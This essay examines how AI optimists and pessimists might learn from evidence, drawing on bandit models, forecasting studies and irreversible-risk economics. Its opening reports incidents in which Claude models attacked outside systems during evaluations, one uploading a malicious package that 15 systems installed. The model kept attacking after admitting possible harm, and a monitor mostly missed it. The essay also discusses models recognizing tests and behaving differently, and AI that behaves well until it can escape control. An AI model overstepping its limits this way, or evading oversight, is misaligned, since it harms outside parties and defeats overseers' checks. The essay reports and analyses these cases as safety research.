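On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that the company's Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organizations. The models were doing exercises in which they had to find a hidden piece of information on a target machine. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to it.

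At first the company thought these were closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were part of a simulation. In September Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident and revised that judgment. Its investigators had rerun parts of the incidents with altered evidence and examined the models' internal activity. They concluded that the models had been biased toward believing the targets were simulated and had pursued their task recklessly. They called both faults misalignment, meaning that a model acts against its developers' intentions.

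A pessimist would point to the worst case, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. When investigators made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged a greater possibility of harm but attacked anyway. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's pre-release testing had given no warning of misbehavior this severe. One of its monitoring systems would probably have missed the incident too, because the model's reasoning led it to classify the actions as having no real consequences. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't.

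An optimist could cite the same assessment as evidence that this is an engineering problem and that engineers are solving it. The models never pursued goals beyond the exercise, hid what they had done or worked with other models. Anthropic thinks the behavior seen in these tests is unlikely in ordinary use, where its products also have safeguards that the tests lacked. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% and 33% for two newer models. Extra training on when to stop also reduced the biased reasoning.

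Some details support either reading. One model stopped its attack as soon as it realized the target was real, which is reassuring, but it usually carried on when investigators reran it from points in the same incident. Anthropic also searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no other incident as severe. This apparently very low rate means little unless we know how many of those records gave a model the opportunity to do such harm.

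Anthropic reports that its own researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant, even though they could study the same records. Sharing evidence therefore does not guarantee agreement about it.

### Systems that may recognize a test

A drug works the same way whether or not anyone is studying it, but an AI model may recognize a test and behave better than it otherwise would. Anthropic expects this to make its auditing harder as models improve.

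Suppose a safe system passes a certain test 95% of the time. If a dangerous system passes 30% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds that the system is safe by about 3.2. If the dangerous system can recognize the test and passes 90% of the time, a pass multiplies those odds by only about 1.06. As with Palmer's ulcer study, repeating the test helps little, because a system that recognizes it once will probably recognize it again.

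A model that recognizes a test may also behave worse. In Anthropic's simulated exercises, the newer models took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were fake. They might have been more careful in a real situation. But Mythos 5 had written much the same thing on the real internet, so a model's tendency to call its surroundings fake may be part of the danger. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a simulation realistic enough that the model takes it for real, which is hard to build.

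### When people discount each other's results

People may also doubt the evidence itself when it comes from somebody they disagree with. O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) model this in *Scientific Polarization*, with chronic Lyme disease as one example. Doctors have argued for decades about whether the infection can survive a short course of antibiotics, although they see similar patients and can read the same articles. Each side thinks the other is incompetent or corrupt, and discounts its findings.

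The model is Zollman's bandit with a complete network, so everybody hears about every result. When a colleague reports a result, an agent trusts the report to some degree t, between 0 and 1, and updates by a weighted average:

new credence = t × (credence if the report is true) + (1 − t) × (credence if it is false).

Her trust falls as the distance between her credence and her colleague's grows, and a multiplier, m, determines how quickly. Once the distance reaches 1/m, she ignores the report and her credence does not change.

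In an example with m = 2, agents ignore anyone whose credence differs from theirs by 0.5 or more, and B succeeds either 60% or 40% of the time. An agent with a credence of 0.6 pulls B ten times and gets seven successes, which raises her credence to 0.88. A skeptic with a credence of 0.3 would rise to 0.68 if she fully trusted the report, but she rises only to 0.45. Both have moved toward the truth, but the gap between their credences has grown from 0.30 to 0.43, so the skeptic will trust the next report less.

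O'Connor and Weatherall ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings, with groups of 2 to 20 agents. Without mistrust, every group reached agreement, usually on the better arm. Across all settings, 40% of runs ended in agreement on the better arm, 10% in agreement on the worse one, and 50% in permanent division. They warn against taking these percentages too seriously, since the results depend on the settings, but greater mistrust consistently led to more division and more false beliefs. Division was slightly more common in a variant where agents suspected distant colleagues of trying to mislead them and sometimes moved away from what the evidence supported.

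With milder mistrust, at m = 1, groups still agreed in the end but took two or three times as long. Supporters of separation want something like this slower agreement, and O'Connor and Weatherall accept that temporary polarization might help a community test every theory. They add that mistrust is reasonable when some sources are biased, as the tobacco industry's research committee was. A pessimist who discounts a company's report on the safety of its own products has a similar reason. For Lyme disease, O'Connor and Weatherall suggest a review by neutral researchers, whom each side might trust more than it trusts its opponents.

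In the phlogiston simulation by Hallgren and colleagues, the gas observers and the mass observers became divided without any mistrust between them. The two theories started with opposite average predictions about the mass of a burned solid but the same average prediction about gas uptake, so data on gas were poor evidence of which theory was right.

In another of their experiments, the evidence shifted toward the oxygen theory partway through. Four agents saw the shift clearly, and twenty saw only faint signs of it. The twenty became almost certain of the oxygen theory when agents shared how strongly they favored each theory. When agents shared only what each theory predicted, the twenty moved toward it more slowly than when nobody communicated.

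These two models support opposite advice about whether to tell people which side you are on. In Hallgren and colleagues' phlogiston simulation, an agent's verdict passes on the evidence behind it, while in O'Connor and Weatherall's model, the verdict gives others a reason to distrust the agent's data. Sharing verdicts worked in the phlogiston simulation because some agents had good evidence. If neither AI optimists nor pessimists have evidence comparable to the mass measurements, their verdicts will mostly pass on their starting beliefs.

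### Forecasters who tried to agree

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested whether long discussion brings people who disagree about AI risk closer together. In April and May 2023, 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 spent eight weeks reading background material, making forecasts and arguing online and in video calls. Eleven were skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven were experts concerned about the risk. The median skeptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

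The skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, though many participants did not credit their changes to arguments made during the project. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain how little the forecasts changed.

Participants also looked for cruxes, the questions whose answers would change their forecasts most. Most of these would be resolved by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, in expectation, close about 5% of the gap between the median pair, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. The two groups mostly wanted different evidence. The concerned group's best questions were about alignment research, while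 the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking by AI. The skeptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, so they would learn more from a finding that confirmed such an argument than they had from the argument itself.

Waiting will not settle the question either. If we treat the final medians of 0.12% and 20% as rival hypotheses, a century that ends without a catastrophe multiplies the odds in the skeptics' favor by 0.9988/0.80, or 1.25. Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely in 2023 would then be only 56% confident that the skeptics had been right.

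Much of the disagreement was about timing. The skeptics gave a median probability of 30% and the concerned group 40% when asked about a wider range of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years. But the skeptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. A decade without a catastrophe is therefore little evidence against a danger that one side expects in 400 years.

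So far, accuracy about the near future has not shown which side to trust about the distant future. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about threats to humanity, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. According to *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups underestimated AI progress. On four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts 24.6%. Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy had no significant correlation with their views on long-term risk.

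Views about AI's general importance have moved more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares forecasts that 264 experts and superforecasters made about nine months apart. They predicted AI's impact by 2040 on a scale where credit cards rate 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between them, although 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier forecast. The survey covered importance rather than catastrophe, and AI systems improved in plain view during those months. The narrower gap is some evidence that the groups' views converge when there are visible results to learn from.

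### Separation when evidence is scarce

Scarce evidence strengthens the case for separation. As in the Zollman effect, a community that reacts together to a few weak results can give up on a view too early. If each release carried a 10% chance of catastrophe, six releases in a row would still pass without a catastrophe 53% of the time. If the whole field then lost interest in catastrophic risk, it would stop running the tests that might have corrected its mistake, whereas an organization of committed pessimists would keep running them.

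But separation cannot protect the field quite as it protects Zollman's agents, who may keep testing an option because they have not heard about each other's failures. Everybody hears about a frontier release and knows that no catastrophe followed. Separate organizations can have different evidence only if they produce it through their own tests and studies. The benefit depends on how well that evidence distinguishes the two views and on somebody eventually comparing the results.

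If the evidence cannot distinguish the views at all, no result changes the odds. An organization that starts at 1% and another that starts at 10% will still be at 1% and 10% ten years later, whether they share all their results or none. Keeping the organizations separate preserves their starting beliefs but gives neither a way to find out that it is wrong.

Starting beliefs about AI risk are a poor thing to preserve, because they can depend heavily on how people divide up the possibilities, even when nobody has learned anything new about AI. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) examines a model in which AI destroys humanity only if four safeguards all fail: technical limits on AI, a ban on research, alignment and human oversight. Somebody who knows nothing about these safeguards might give each a 50% chance of holding if the others have failed, which makes the chance of destruction 0.5^4,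 or 6.25%. Adding one unknown safeguard on the same terms lowers it to about 3.1%, and adding four lowers it to 0.39%. But some methods of oversight would work only if alignment or a research ban had already succeeded, and allowing for this raises the original figure to about 10.4%.

*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mainly from ignorance rather than randomness, and that a single probability is often the wrong way to express it. Its example is a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and could be as high as 4/6, and a decision-maker who cares about stars needs to know both numbers. If the evidence about AI leaves a similarly wide range, the optimists' 1% and the pessimists' 10% may both lie inside it.

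## What changes when one failed trial could be the last?

In Zollman's simulations, the only lasting error was to give up on B too early. If trying B once could bring ruin, as pessimists fear a frontier AI release could, then trying it too early would also be a lasting error. Stubbornness and sparse links between agents keep them trying B, so either would make that error more likely.

This also affects how we should judge a group that stops trying B. Zollman made B the better arm, so a run in which every agent went back to A was a failure to learn. If every AI company withheld its most capable systems, a pessimist would call that a success, since a system nobody builds can't harm anyone. An optimist would reply that people might be going without medicines and wealth they could safely have had. As long as nobody pulls B, it produces no new results that could show which of them is right.

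### The price of learning by surviving

Suppose, as an illustration, that a risky arm is equally likely to be harmless or dangerous, and that each pull of a dangerous arm carries a 5% chance of ruin. A group that plans twenty pulls will survive them all if the arm is harmless. If it is dangerous, the group will survive with probability 0.95^20, or 36%. The overall chance of ruin is therefore half of 64%, or 32%. If all twenty pulls are quiet, Bayes' rule still gives the dangerous hypothesis

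0.36 / (0.36 + 1) ≈ 26%.

The group has accepted nearly a one-in-three chance of ruin, and if it survives, it still can't be confident that the arm is safe.

In the ordinary bandit model, agents eventually abandon a bad arm because of its poor results. When one failure could be the last, each pull without a disaster is evidence that the arm is harmless. A group using a dangerous arm therefore grows more confident that it is safe, until one pull ruins the group.

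We might expect a smaller danger per pull to make this kind of learning cheaper, but it doesn't. If ruin and survival are the only possible evidence, a group that starts with credence p that the arm is dangerous, and keeps pulling until that credence falls to q, faces a chance of ruin of

(p − q) / (1 − q).

The reason is that a group's possible later credences, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the credence it started with. Ruin counts as a credence of 1, because only a dangerous arm can cause it. So the formula for the risk of ruin doesn't include the danger per pull. At 0.5% per pull instead of 5%, the group would need about 205 quiet pulls instead of 20 to get from 50% to 26%, and run the same 32% risk of ruin along the way.

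| Credence that the arm is dangerous, before | Credence after enough quiet pulls | Chance of ruin on the way |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 26% | 32% |
| 50% | 10% | 44% |
| 50% | 1% | 49% |
| 10% | 1% | 9% |

Having several groups at work speeds up learning in the ordinary model, but with this arm it speeds up ruin just as much. If five groups make twenty pulls each, and ruin for one group ruins them all, the overall chance of ruin is half of 1 − 0.95^100, or almost 50%. If they survive, they can be more than 99% sure that the arm is harmless, but they have already taken nearly all the risk it could ever pose.

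Wu and O'Connor recognize a milder form of this problem. They note that nuclear bomb tests contaminate the test site with radioactive material, and conclude that diversity of practice is not always worth promoting, even when it would bring important knowledge. They also discuss equipoise, a rule of medical ethics under which doctors may enroll patients in a trial only if they are unsure which treatment is better. When a profession is divided, funders can respect the rule by paying each group of researchers to test the treatment it prefers. This resembles the case for letting AI optimists and pessimists each pursue their own approach, except that patients in a medical trial have agreed to take part.

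### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied a similar choice about land. A developer can build on a wild valley this year or next, but nobody can turn a built-up valley back into a wild one. Arrow and Fisher showed that if people will learn more about the valley's worth later, leaving it alone has extra value because it keeps both choices open. This is true even for a decision-maker who doesn't mind risk. Economists call this extra value "option value".

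Suppose a new AI system is equally likely to bring a benefit worth 100 or an irreversible loss of 80. Releasing it today has an expected value of 10, which is better than never releasing it. Suppose also that a year of research would show which kind of system it is, but the delay would reduce the benefit to 90. If the developers wait, they will release the system only if it is beneficial, so they have a 50% chance of gaining 90 and a 50% chance of gaining and losing nothing. Waiting has an expected value of 45, which is 35 more than releasing today.

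That advantage depends on research being able to reveal the danger without a release. Otherwise, the developers will face the same risk a year later with less to gain. Agents in the bandit model are always in that position.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply similar reasoning to technologies such as generative AI. In their model, each sector of an economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some sectors that switched will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes a future disaster less likely, so the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, starting where it could do the least damage. Adoption should usually speed up only once society is fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

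They also found that if the possible damage is large, a faster-improving technology should be adopted more slowly. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. And when output is growing quickly, most of the benefit lies in the future, so a short delay loses little of it.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same rate however many sectors have adopted the technology. They argue that people can discover many misuses of a technology before its use is widespread. This seems reasonable for disinformation or cyberattacks, but it is less reasonable for a danger that appears only when somebody builds a more capable system, because going slowly would then delay the evidence along with the damage. The disaster in their model is also much less severe than ruin, since some sectors lose output while the rest of the economy carries on.

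### Failures that leave time to stop

Some dangerous technologies fail in ways that people survive and can learn from. *Breakdowns* (Keller and Rady, 2015) studies how several users should try out a machine that may be unreliable. One of its examples is the lithium-ion battery in aircraft. After people suspected these batteries of causing fires on Boeing's 787, Airbus went back to nickel-cadmium batteries for its A350.

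In the simplest version, a safe machine has a known running cost. A risky machine is either good and never fails, or bad and breaks down at random at a known average rate. The users' risky machines are either all good or all bad, and everybody sees every breakdown. If the users cooperate and are optimistic enough to begin, they should all use the risky machine until the first breakdown, then all switch permanently to the safe one. Because they can stop, it is worth trying a machine they think is probably bad.

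To see how much this depends on being able to stop, suppose the safe machine costs 1 a year. The risky machine, if bad, breaks down once every ten years on average, and each breakdown costs 20. Users discount the future at 5% a year. Someone who considered only current costs would use the risky machine if she thought it less than 50% likely to be bad. The table gives the highest credence that the machine is bad at which users who also consider future costs should still try it. The first row comes from Keller and Rady's formula, and the other two change what a breakdown does.

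| What a breakdown does | One user | Five cooperating users |
|---|---|---|
| Costs 20 to the user whose machine failed | 75% | 92% |
| Costs 20 to every user | 75% | 55% |
| Leaves every user paying 100 a year forever | 1.5% | 1.1% |

In the first row, five users should be more willing to try the machine than one, because each is harmed only by her own breakdowns but learns from everybody's. Keller and Rady found that having other users makes each one bolder even when they don't cooperate, though less than when they do. In the second row, having other users should make each one more cautious, since every extra machine can harm everyone. In the third row, there is nothing to switch to after the first breakdown, so users should try the machine only if they are almost certain that it is good.

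A danger that gives warnings lies between these cases. Suppose again that an arm is equally likely to be harmless or dangerous, but that each pull of a dangerous arm has a 5% chance of ruin and a 20% chance of a survivable failure, which a harmless arm never produces. A group that stops at the first such failure faces a 10% chance of ruin over twenty pulls, compared with 32% without warnings, because the warning usually comes first. Twenty pulls with neither outcome would also be much stronger evidence of safety, lowering the group's credence that the arm is dangerous to 0.3%.

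Suppose five groups pull this arm once a round for up to twenty rounds. If they tell each other about warnings and all stop at the first, the chance of ruin is 15%. If each group learns only of its own warnings, the chance is 34%. The lack of communication that protects Zollman's sparse groups more than doubles the chance of ruin here, so groups facing warnings of this kind are safer communicating more.

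Hearing about a warning is not enough, of course, if an organization puts it down to a rival's careless engineering.

Warnings must also come early enough to act on. In Liski and Salanié's *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (2026), a planner controls a quantity such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Crossing an unknown threshold triggers a catastrophe, but only after a random delay. They compare this to skating on thin ice, where the first crack may come well before the ice gives way. A skater who noticed the crack could turn back, but the planner can't tell that the threshold has been crossed.

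Suppose a release had a 50% chance of triggering a catastrophe, with an average delay of ten years. After five years without a catastrophe, the chance that one is still coming would be 38%. If catastrophes came immediately, surviving the release would have shown that it was safe. So when harm takes time to appear, counting releases that have not yet caused harm overstates how much we have learned.

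Liski and Salanié found that a greater chance of having already triggered a catastrophe can justify either more caution or less. If cutting back would greatly reduce the damage, the planner should cut back sharply at first and may expand again after a long period without a catastrophe. If cutting back would barely reduce the damage, the planner should enjoy the benefits while they last. Anyone who argues that it is too late to slow AI down must therefore show that slowing down would no longer reduce the harm.

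### Asking instead of trying

Computer scientists have a related problem with learning algorithms. Most algorithms with mathematical guarantees work by trying every kind of behavior, and they count as successful if their average loss per round shrinks toward zero. An algorithm that makes 100 errors in 10,000 rounds has an error rate of 1%, but if each error carries a 5% chance of ruin, it has a 0.6% chance of surviving all 100.

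Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore judge an agent by its chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole period, which is the product of its chances in each round. The agent never sees these chances, since in real life people see only whether a catastrophe happened. But it can ask a mentor what to do, and it can rely on an action the mentor approved in one situation being nearly as safe in a very similar one.

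Their first result is that, in the worst case, an agent that asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the long run, even if the mentor could avoid one with certainty. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, each with its own correct action. Advice about one region doesn't help in another, so the agent eventually has to guess too often.

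The second result is more hopeful. If the mentor's behavior is simple enough that an algorithm could learn it where errors are harmless, an agent can eventually avoid catastrophe almost as well as the mentor while asking for help less and less often. The agent mostly does what it has learned, and asks for help when the situation is too different from every case in which it saw the mentor choose the action it is considering. A follow-up by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, shows that such an agent can also earn high rewards in a world where some changes are permanent.

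An agent may have to keep asking questions for a long time. Under the 2024 guarantee, the number of questions can grow roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where T is the number of rounds and n is the number of features in which situations can differ. If we ignore constants, that is about 100,000 questions in a million rounds when n is 1, and about 720,000 when n is 10.

Without a mentor or some other source of knowledge, an agent faces what the 2025 paper calls the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One of two untried actions leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and the agent has no way to know which is which. Frontier AI may be closer to this case, because nobody has experience with systems more capable than any yet built, so nobody can act as a reliable mentor. Pessimists can still help optimists notice that a situation is unfamiliar. An organization that has little contact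 with pessimists would have to notice this without their help.

### Trial and error with older technologies

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that demanding safety in advance did more harm than good. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter dated four days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Wildavsky (1979) attacked the idea that people should try nothing new without a guarantee against error. He argued that nobody can give such a guarantee and that the steam engine would never have met this requirement. Early versions of a technology are rarely reliable. They become safer as people use them and correct their faults, so a society that runs fewer trials leaves more faults uncorrected.

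He also argued that we can imagine endless harms, and that guarding against them all would use up the resources we need to deal with the ones we failed to imagine. He put more trust in resilience, the ability to recover from the unexpected, and wanted a variety of energy sources so that no single failure could do too much damage. Caution also has drawbacks that are easy to miss. Gans (2024) cites research finding that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability.

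This argument depends on the errors being small. Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a review of Wildavsky's later book *Searching for Safety*, describes how a free society lets very large numbers of people make small ventures into the unknown, so that when some fail, everyone else learns from it. Nobody can learn from a venture that ruins everyone. Wildavsky made some allowance for this. In the letter, he said he would still guard against the most likely or most dangerous harms, and would want to limit nuclear power if it were about to dominate the energy industry. In *Searching for Safety*, he agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

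Pessimists can therefore accept most of what he said and claim AI as an exception. He might reply that anybody can claim an exception by imagining a bad enough outcome. He also complained that people sometimes give extra weight to the worst outcomes in a risk assessment and then add a margin of caution at the end, which counts the same fear twice.

Morone and Woodhouse, who thank Wildavsky for encouraging them, tried to explain in *Averting Catastrophe* (1988) why risky civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States. They expected to find that the government had handled these technologies badly. They also had good reasons to think trial and error would work badly. Some errors could affect the whole planet or be impossible to undo, and the evidence could take decades to appear. Persuasive evidence that the pesticide DDT was harmful took about 25 years to accumulate.

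The history of pesticides surprised Morone and Woodhouse. Farmers began using arsenic compounds in the nineteenth century, and beekeepers soon noticed that their bees were dying. By the 1890s, experts were telling fruit growers not to spray until their trees had finished blossoming. Arsenic kept building up in the soil, however. By the 1920s, some orchards had more than forty times the natural level, and young trees struggled to survive there. Such damage encouraged the search for replacements. DDT and similar chemicals then killed birds and fish, and later pesticides broke down faster. Morone and Woodhouse concluded that slow feedback had delayed learning without preventing it, and that most Americans were safer from pesticides in the 1980s than a generation or two earlier.

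Besides using trial and error, regulators tried to limit the damage that any one failure could do, erred on the side of caution, tested products in advance and concentrated on the most serious hazards. Morone and Woodhouse found the most complete use of these strategies in recombinant DNA research, which transfers genes between organisms. In the 1970s, people feared that altered bacteria would escape from laboratories. Scientists worked under special rules and safeguards, and thousands of experiments caused no known health problems.

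This is good evidence that societies can learn from errors they survive, but weaker evidence about ruin, because Morone and Woodhouse chose a country and a set of technologies in which no catastrophe had happened. They acknowledge that luck may explain the record, and that the environment had been more forgiving than anyone could reasonably have expected. Even after the 1984 leak at Bhopal, India, which killed several thousand people and which they call the worst civilian technological disaster in history, people could still investigate what happened and change the rules.

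### The first critical try

Scientists usually solve hard problems by getting them wrong many times. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that AI is different because alignment, or making a system pursue the goals its developers intend, has to succeed on the "first critical try". This is the first time people run a system that is capable of killing everyone if its alignment has failed. Yudkowsky did not think alignment was impossible in principle, but he thought a failure at this level of capability would leave no one alive to try again.

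The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied later that year. He accepted that there would be a critical try but denied that researchers would reach it without having learned from failures. Weaker systems also fail, and researchers can study how, create small-scale examples of the failures they fear, and find out which remedies work. If capability rises gradually, the first system able to cause a catastrophe may be only slightly more capable than one that people have already studied closely.

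Yudkowsky had argued that many of the worst problems would not appear in weaker systems. A system that has the goal of escaping human control but can't yet do so has a reason to behave well, so its good behavior would be poor evidence of what it would do with more power. On this view, researchers can correct many failures in weak systems and still face a new one on the critical try. The 2026 test incidents were recoverable errors of the kind Christiano's reply depends on, but Anthropic's earlier testing had given no warning of the worst of them.

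Both sides agree that people can learn from weaker systems, but they disagree about how much of what people learn will still be true of the first system that could cause ruin.

### When small trials predict large ones

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) model this question mathematically. Their agent has no mentor. In each round it sees a new case and either abstains, which earns 0 and teaches it nothing, or commits to a policy that it knows works well in familiar cases. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent's one advantage is that the results for two cases a distance d apart differ by at most L × d, where L is a fixed number.

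Suppose L is 0.5 and the most familiar case earns 1. The agent can then be sure of avoiding a loss in any case up to a distance of 2. If it tries a case at distance 1 and earns 0.9, that range extends to 1 + 0.9/0.5, or 2.8. Each successful trial makes a slightly more distant one safe, so the agent can move far from the familiar case in short steps. But Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm can do well if every case it meets is very far from the familiar one, because committing risks an enormous loss and abstaining might mean giving up a gain in every round.

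Optimists expect AI development to resemble the short steps. This requires developers to take small steps and wait long enough after each one for its effects to appear, and it requires that the results not change suddenly. Pessimists doubt each of these conditions. A company might skip intermediate levels of capability to get ahead of its rivals, and a system's behavior might change abruptly once it could evade its supervisors. No value of L would then describe the danger, even if many small steps had gone well.

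Pesticide regulators had an advantage that AI developers lack. People who worked with the chemicals were exposed to much larger doses than consumers, so they often fell ill first. In 1974 the US Environmental Protection Agency approved the pesticide leptophos for use on lettuce and tomatoes. Workers at a Texas plant that manufactured the pesticide developed severe nervous disorders, and after the media reported this, the agency quickly withdrew its approval. Toxicologists can also give laboratory animals more of a chemical than any person will ever eat, and if that does no harm, smaller doses probably won't either.

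AI developers can't test how a more capable system would behave without building one, so they have to reason from weaker systems to stronger ones. They can make tests of an existing model harsher, for example by removing safeguards or giving it opportunities it wouldn't have in ordinary use, but they learn more from these tests about how that model would behave than about how its successors would.

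Recombinant DNA raised a similar question about scale. By the late 1980s, it had an excellent safety record in laboratories, but Morone and Woodhouse report that some observers still worried about the move to industrial vats and the release of altered organisms into the environment. Small laboratory experiments couldn't show what would happen in either case.

### Early choices that close off better ones

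Irreversible choices can also be a reason for more diversity. In the landscape models, people who adopt the best approach available today may lose the chance to reach a better one later, as the fully connected groups did in Derex and Boyd's remedy experiment. Wu and O'Connor argue that such problems call for more radical exploration than bandit problems do. In a bandit problem, an option that looks worse is worth testing because it might be better than it looks, whereas in a landscape even an option that really is worse can be worth developing because it may lead to something else. Their example is a drug that is inferior to the standard treatment on its own but extremely effective in combination with another therapy. If doctors stop studying the drug after the first comparison, they will never find the combination.

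Suppose one approach to AI safety scores 60 and will not improve. A second scores 40, but further work has a 30% chance of raising it to 100. The second has an expected score of 58, so a field that must commit itself today should choose the first and will end up with 60. If some researchers keep developing the second, the field can wait to see how it turns out and use whichever is better. Its expected score is then

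0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 60 = 72.

The extra 12 points are another example of option value. The field loses them if everyone adopts the first approach and nobody keeps the skills and tools needed for the second.

AI developers could make such a choice without meaning to. If every company builds the same kind of system, safety methods, equipment and trained staff will all suit that kind, and a design that is easier to control may look worse every year only because nobody works on it. Wu and O'Connor caution that researchers at the frontier of a subject seldom know whether they face a bandit problem or a landscape. If they can't tell, giving up the weaker approach is also risky.

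This reason for diversity applies to research and need not involve any additional releases. If five groups pull the same dangerous arm, ruin becomes more likely. But five groups can develop different safety methods without adding to that risk, as long as they can test the methods on systems too weak to cause ruin.

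## What if decisions come before agreement?

Groups that develop different safety methods need time to finish their work and compare it. Groups in the bandit model always have enough time, but a company deciding whether to release an AI system may have to act while researchers still disagree.

Zollman favored connected groups when speed is very important or when people's starting estimates are probably close to the truth. Starting estimates of AI risk can't all be close to the truth when one group's median forecast of catastrophe is 0.12% and another's is 20%. The case for more connection therefore depends on how much time there is.

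### What a slow answer costs

In simulations by Rosenstock and colleagues, groups of 100 agents connected in a complete network reached the right answer 99.12% of the time, after an average of 20 rounds. Groups of the same size connected in a cycle reached it every time, but took an average of 1,977 rounds.

Suppose that in each round there is a 0.1% chance that some outside event, such as a rival's release, forces a decision. If we treat the average times as fixed, the complete network finishes in time with the right answer with probability

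0.9912 × 0.999^20 ≈ 97%,

while for the cycle the probability is

0.999^1,977 ≈ 14%.

| Chance per round of a forced decision | Complete network finishes in time and is right | Cycle finishes in time and is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 97% | 14% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98.9% | 82% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.1% | 98.0% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.1% | 99.8% |

The two networks do equally well when the chance of a forced decision is about 1 in 220,000. At that rate, the average wait for one is more than a hundred times as long as the cycle needs.

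This calculation slightly understates the cycle's performance, because some runs finish early and a group that has not fully agreed may still have most of its members on the better arm. But even if the cycle had the same chance of finishing in each round, however long it had already taken, its 14% would rise only to 34%.

Small groups gain more accuracy from sparse links. Zollman's six-agent networks all found the better arm in about 80% to 90% of runs, and took about 200 to 1,400 rounds on average. Suppose a dense network is at the low end of both ranges and a sparse one is at the high end. If each round has a 0.1% chance of forcing a decision, the dense network finishes in time with the right answer 65% of the time, and the sparse one 22%. The two do equally well when the chance is about 0.01% per round.

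Zollman also found that adding agents helped complete networks agree faster but made cycles take longer, so a growing field of separate organizations might take longer to agree. When B is the worse arm, how soon a group gives it up depends on how well connected it is. If B stands for releasing frontier systems and the pessimists are right, a slower group will make more dangerous releases before it stops.

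### How long is a round?

A round in these models lasts however long agents take to gather a batch of results and tell their neighbors. Agents need about the same total data whatever the batch size, so a group that reports after every 100 pulls needs about a fifth as many rounds as one that reports after every 20.

In AI, a round could be the time between one company's models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, discuss data on 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5 in 2022, or about one every four months. Laboratory tests can produce results much faster.

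| Length of a round | Complete network, 100 agents (20 rounds) | Fastest six-agent networks (200) | Slowest six-agent networks (1,400) | Cycle, 100 agents (1,977) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 20 days | 7 months | 4 years | 5 years |
| One week | 5 months | 4 years | 27 years | 38 years |
| Four months | 7 years | 67 years | 467 years | 659 years |

Faster research does not necessarily give a group more rounds before it has to decide. If AI tools halve both the time it takes to test a system and the time until the next decision, the number of rounds stays the same. Some evidence, such as how people behave after a year of using a system, can't come any faster, so it will arrive too late for more of the decisions it could have informed.

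### Exploring with a short horizon

The benefits of exploration come later, so it is worth less when fewer rounds are left. Suppose everybody knows that approach A earns 50 a round. Approach B earns 60 if it is good and 40 if it is bad. B has only a 10% chance of being good, but trying it for one round will show which it is.

On average the trial earns 42, which is 8 less than A. If B is good, the group will earn an extra 10 in every later round, so each later round adds 1 to the trial's expected value. The trial makes up its expected loss only if at least eight rounds follow it. If the group needs five rounds to find out whether B is good, the expected loss is 40, and at least 40 more rounds must follow. The Zollman effect appears when results are noisy and a test takes a long time, which is also when exploration needs the most later rounds to make up its losses.

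In the 1970s the statistician John Gittins developed a general rule for a decision-maker who thinks that every round has the same chance of being the last. She gives each arm an index, now known as the Gittins index. It is the guaranteed payoff per round at which she would be indifferent between taking that payoff forever and trying the arm first, with the guaranteed payoff to fall back on. Her best policy is always to pull the arm with the highest index. In this example, B's index is

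(42 − 36s) / (1 − 0.9s),

where s is the chance that another round will follow. The index is 58.3 when s is 99%, 50.5 when it is 90%, and 43.6 when it is 50%. A's index is always 50, so she should try B in the first two cases but not in the third.

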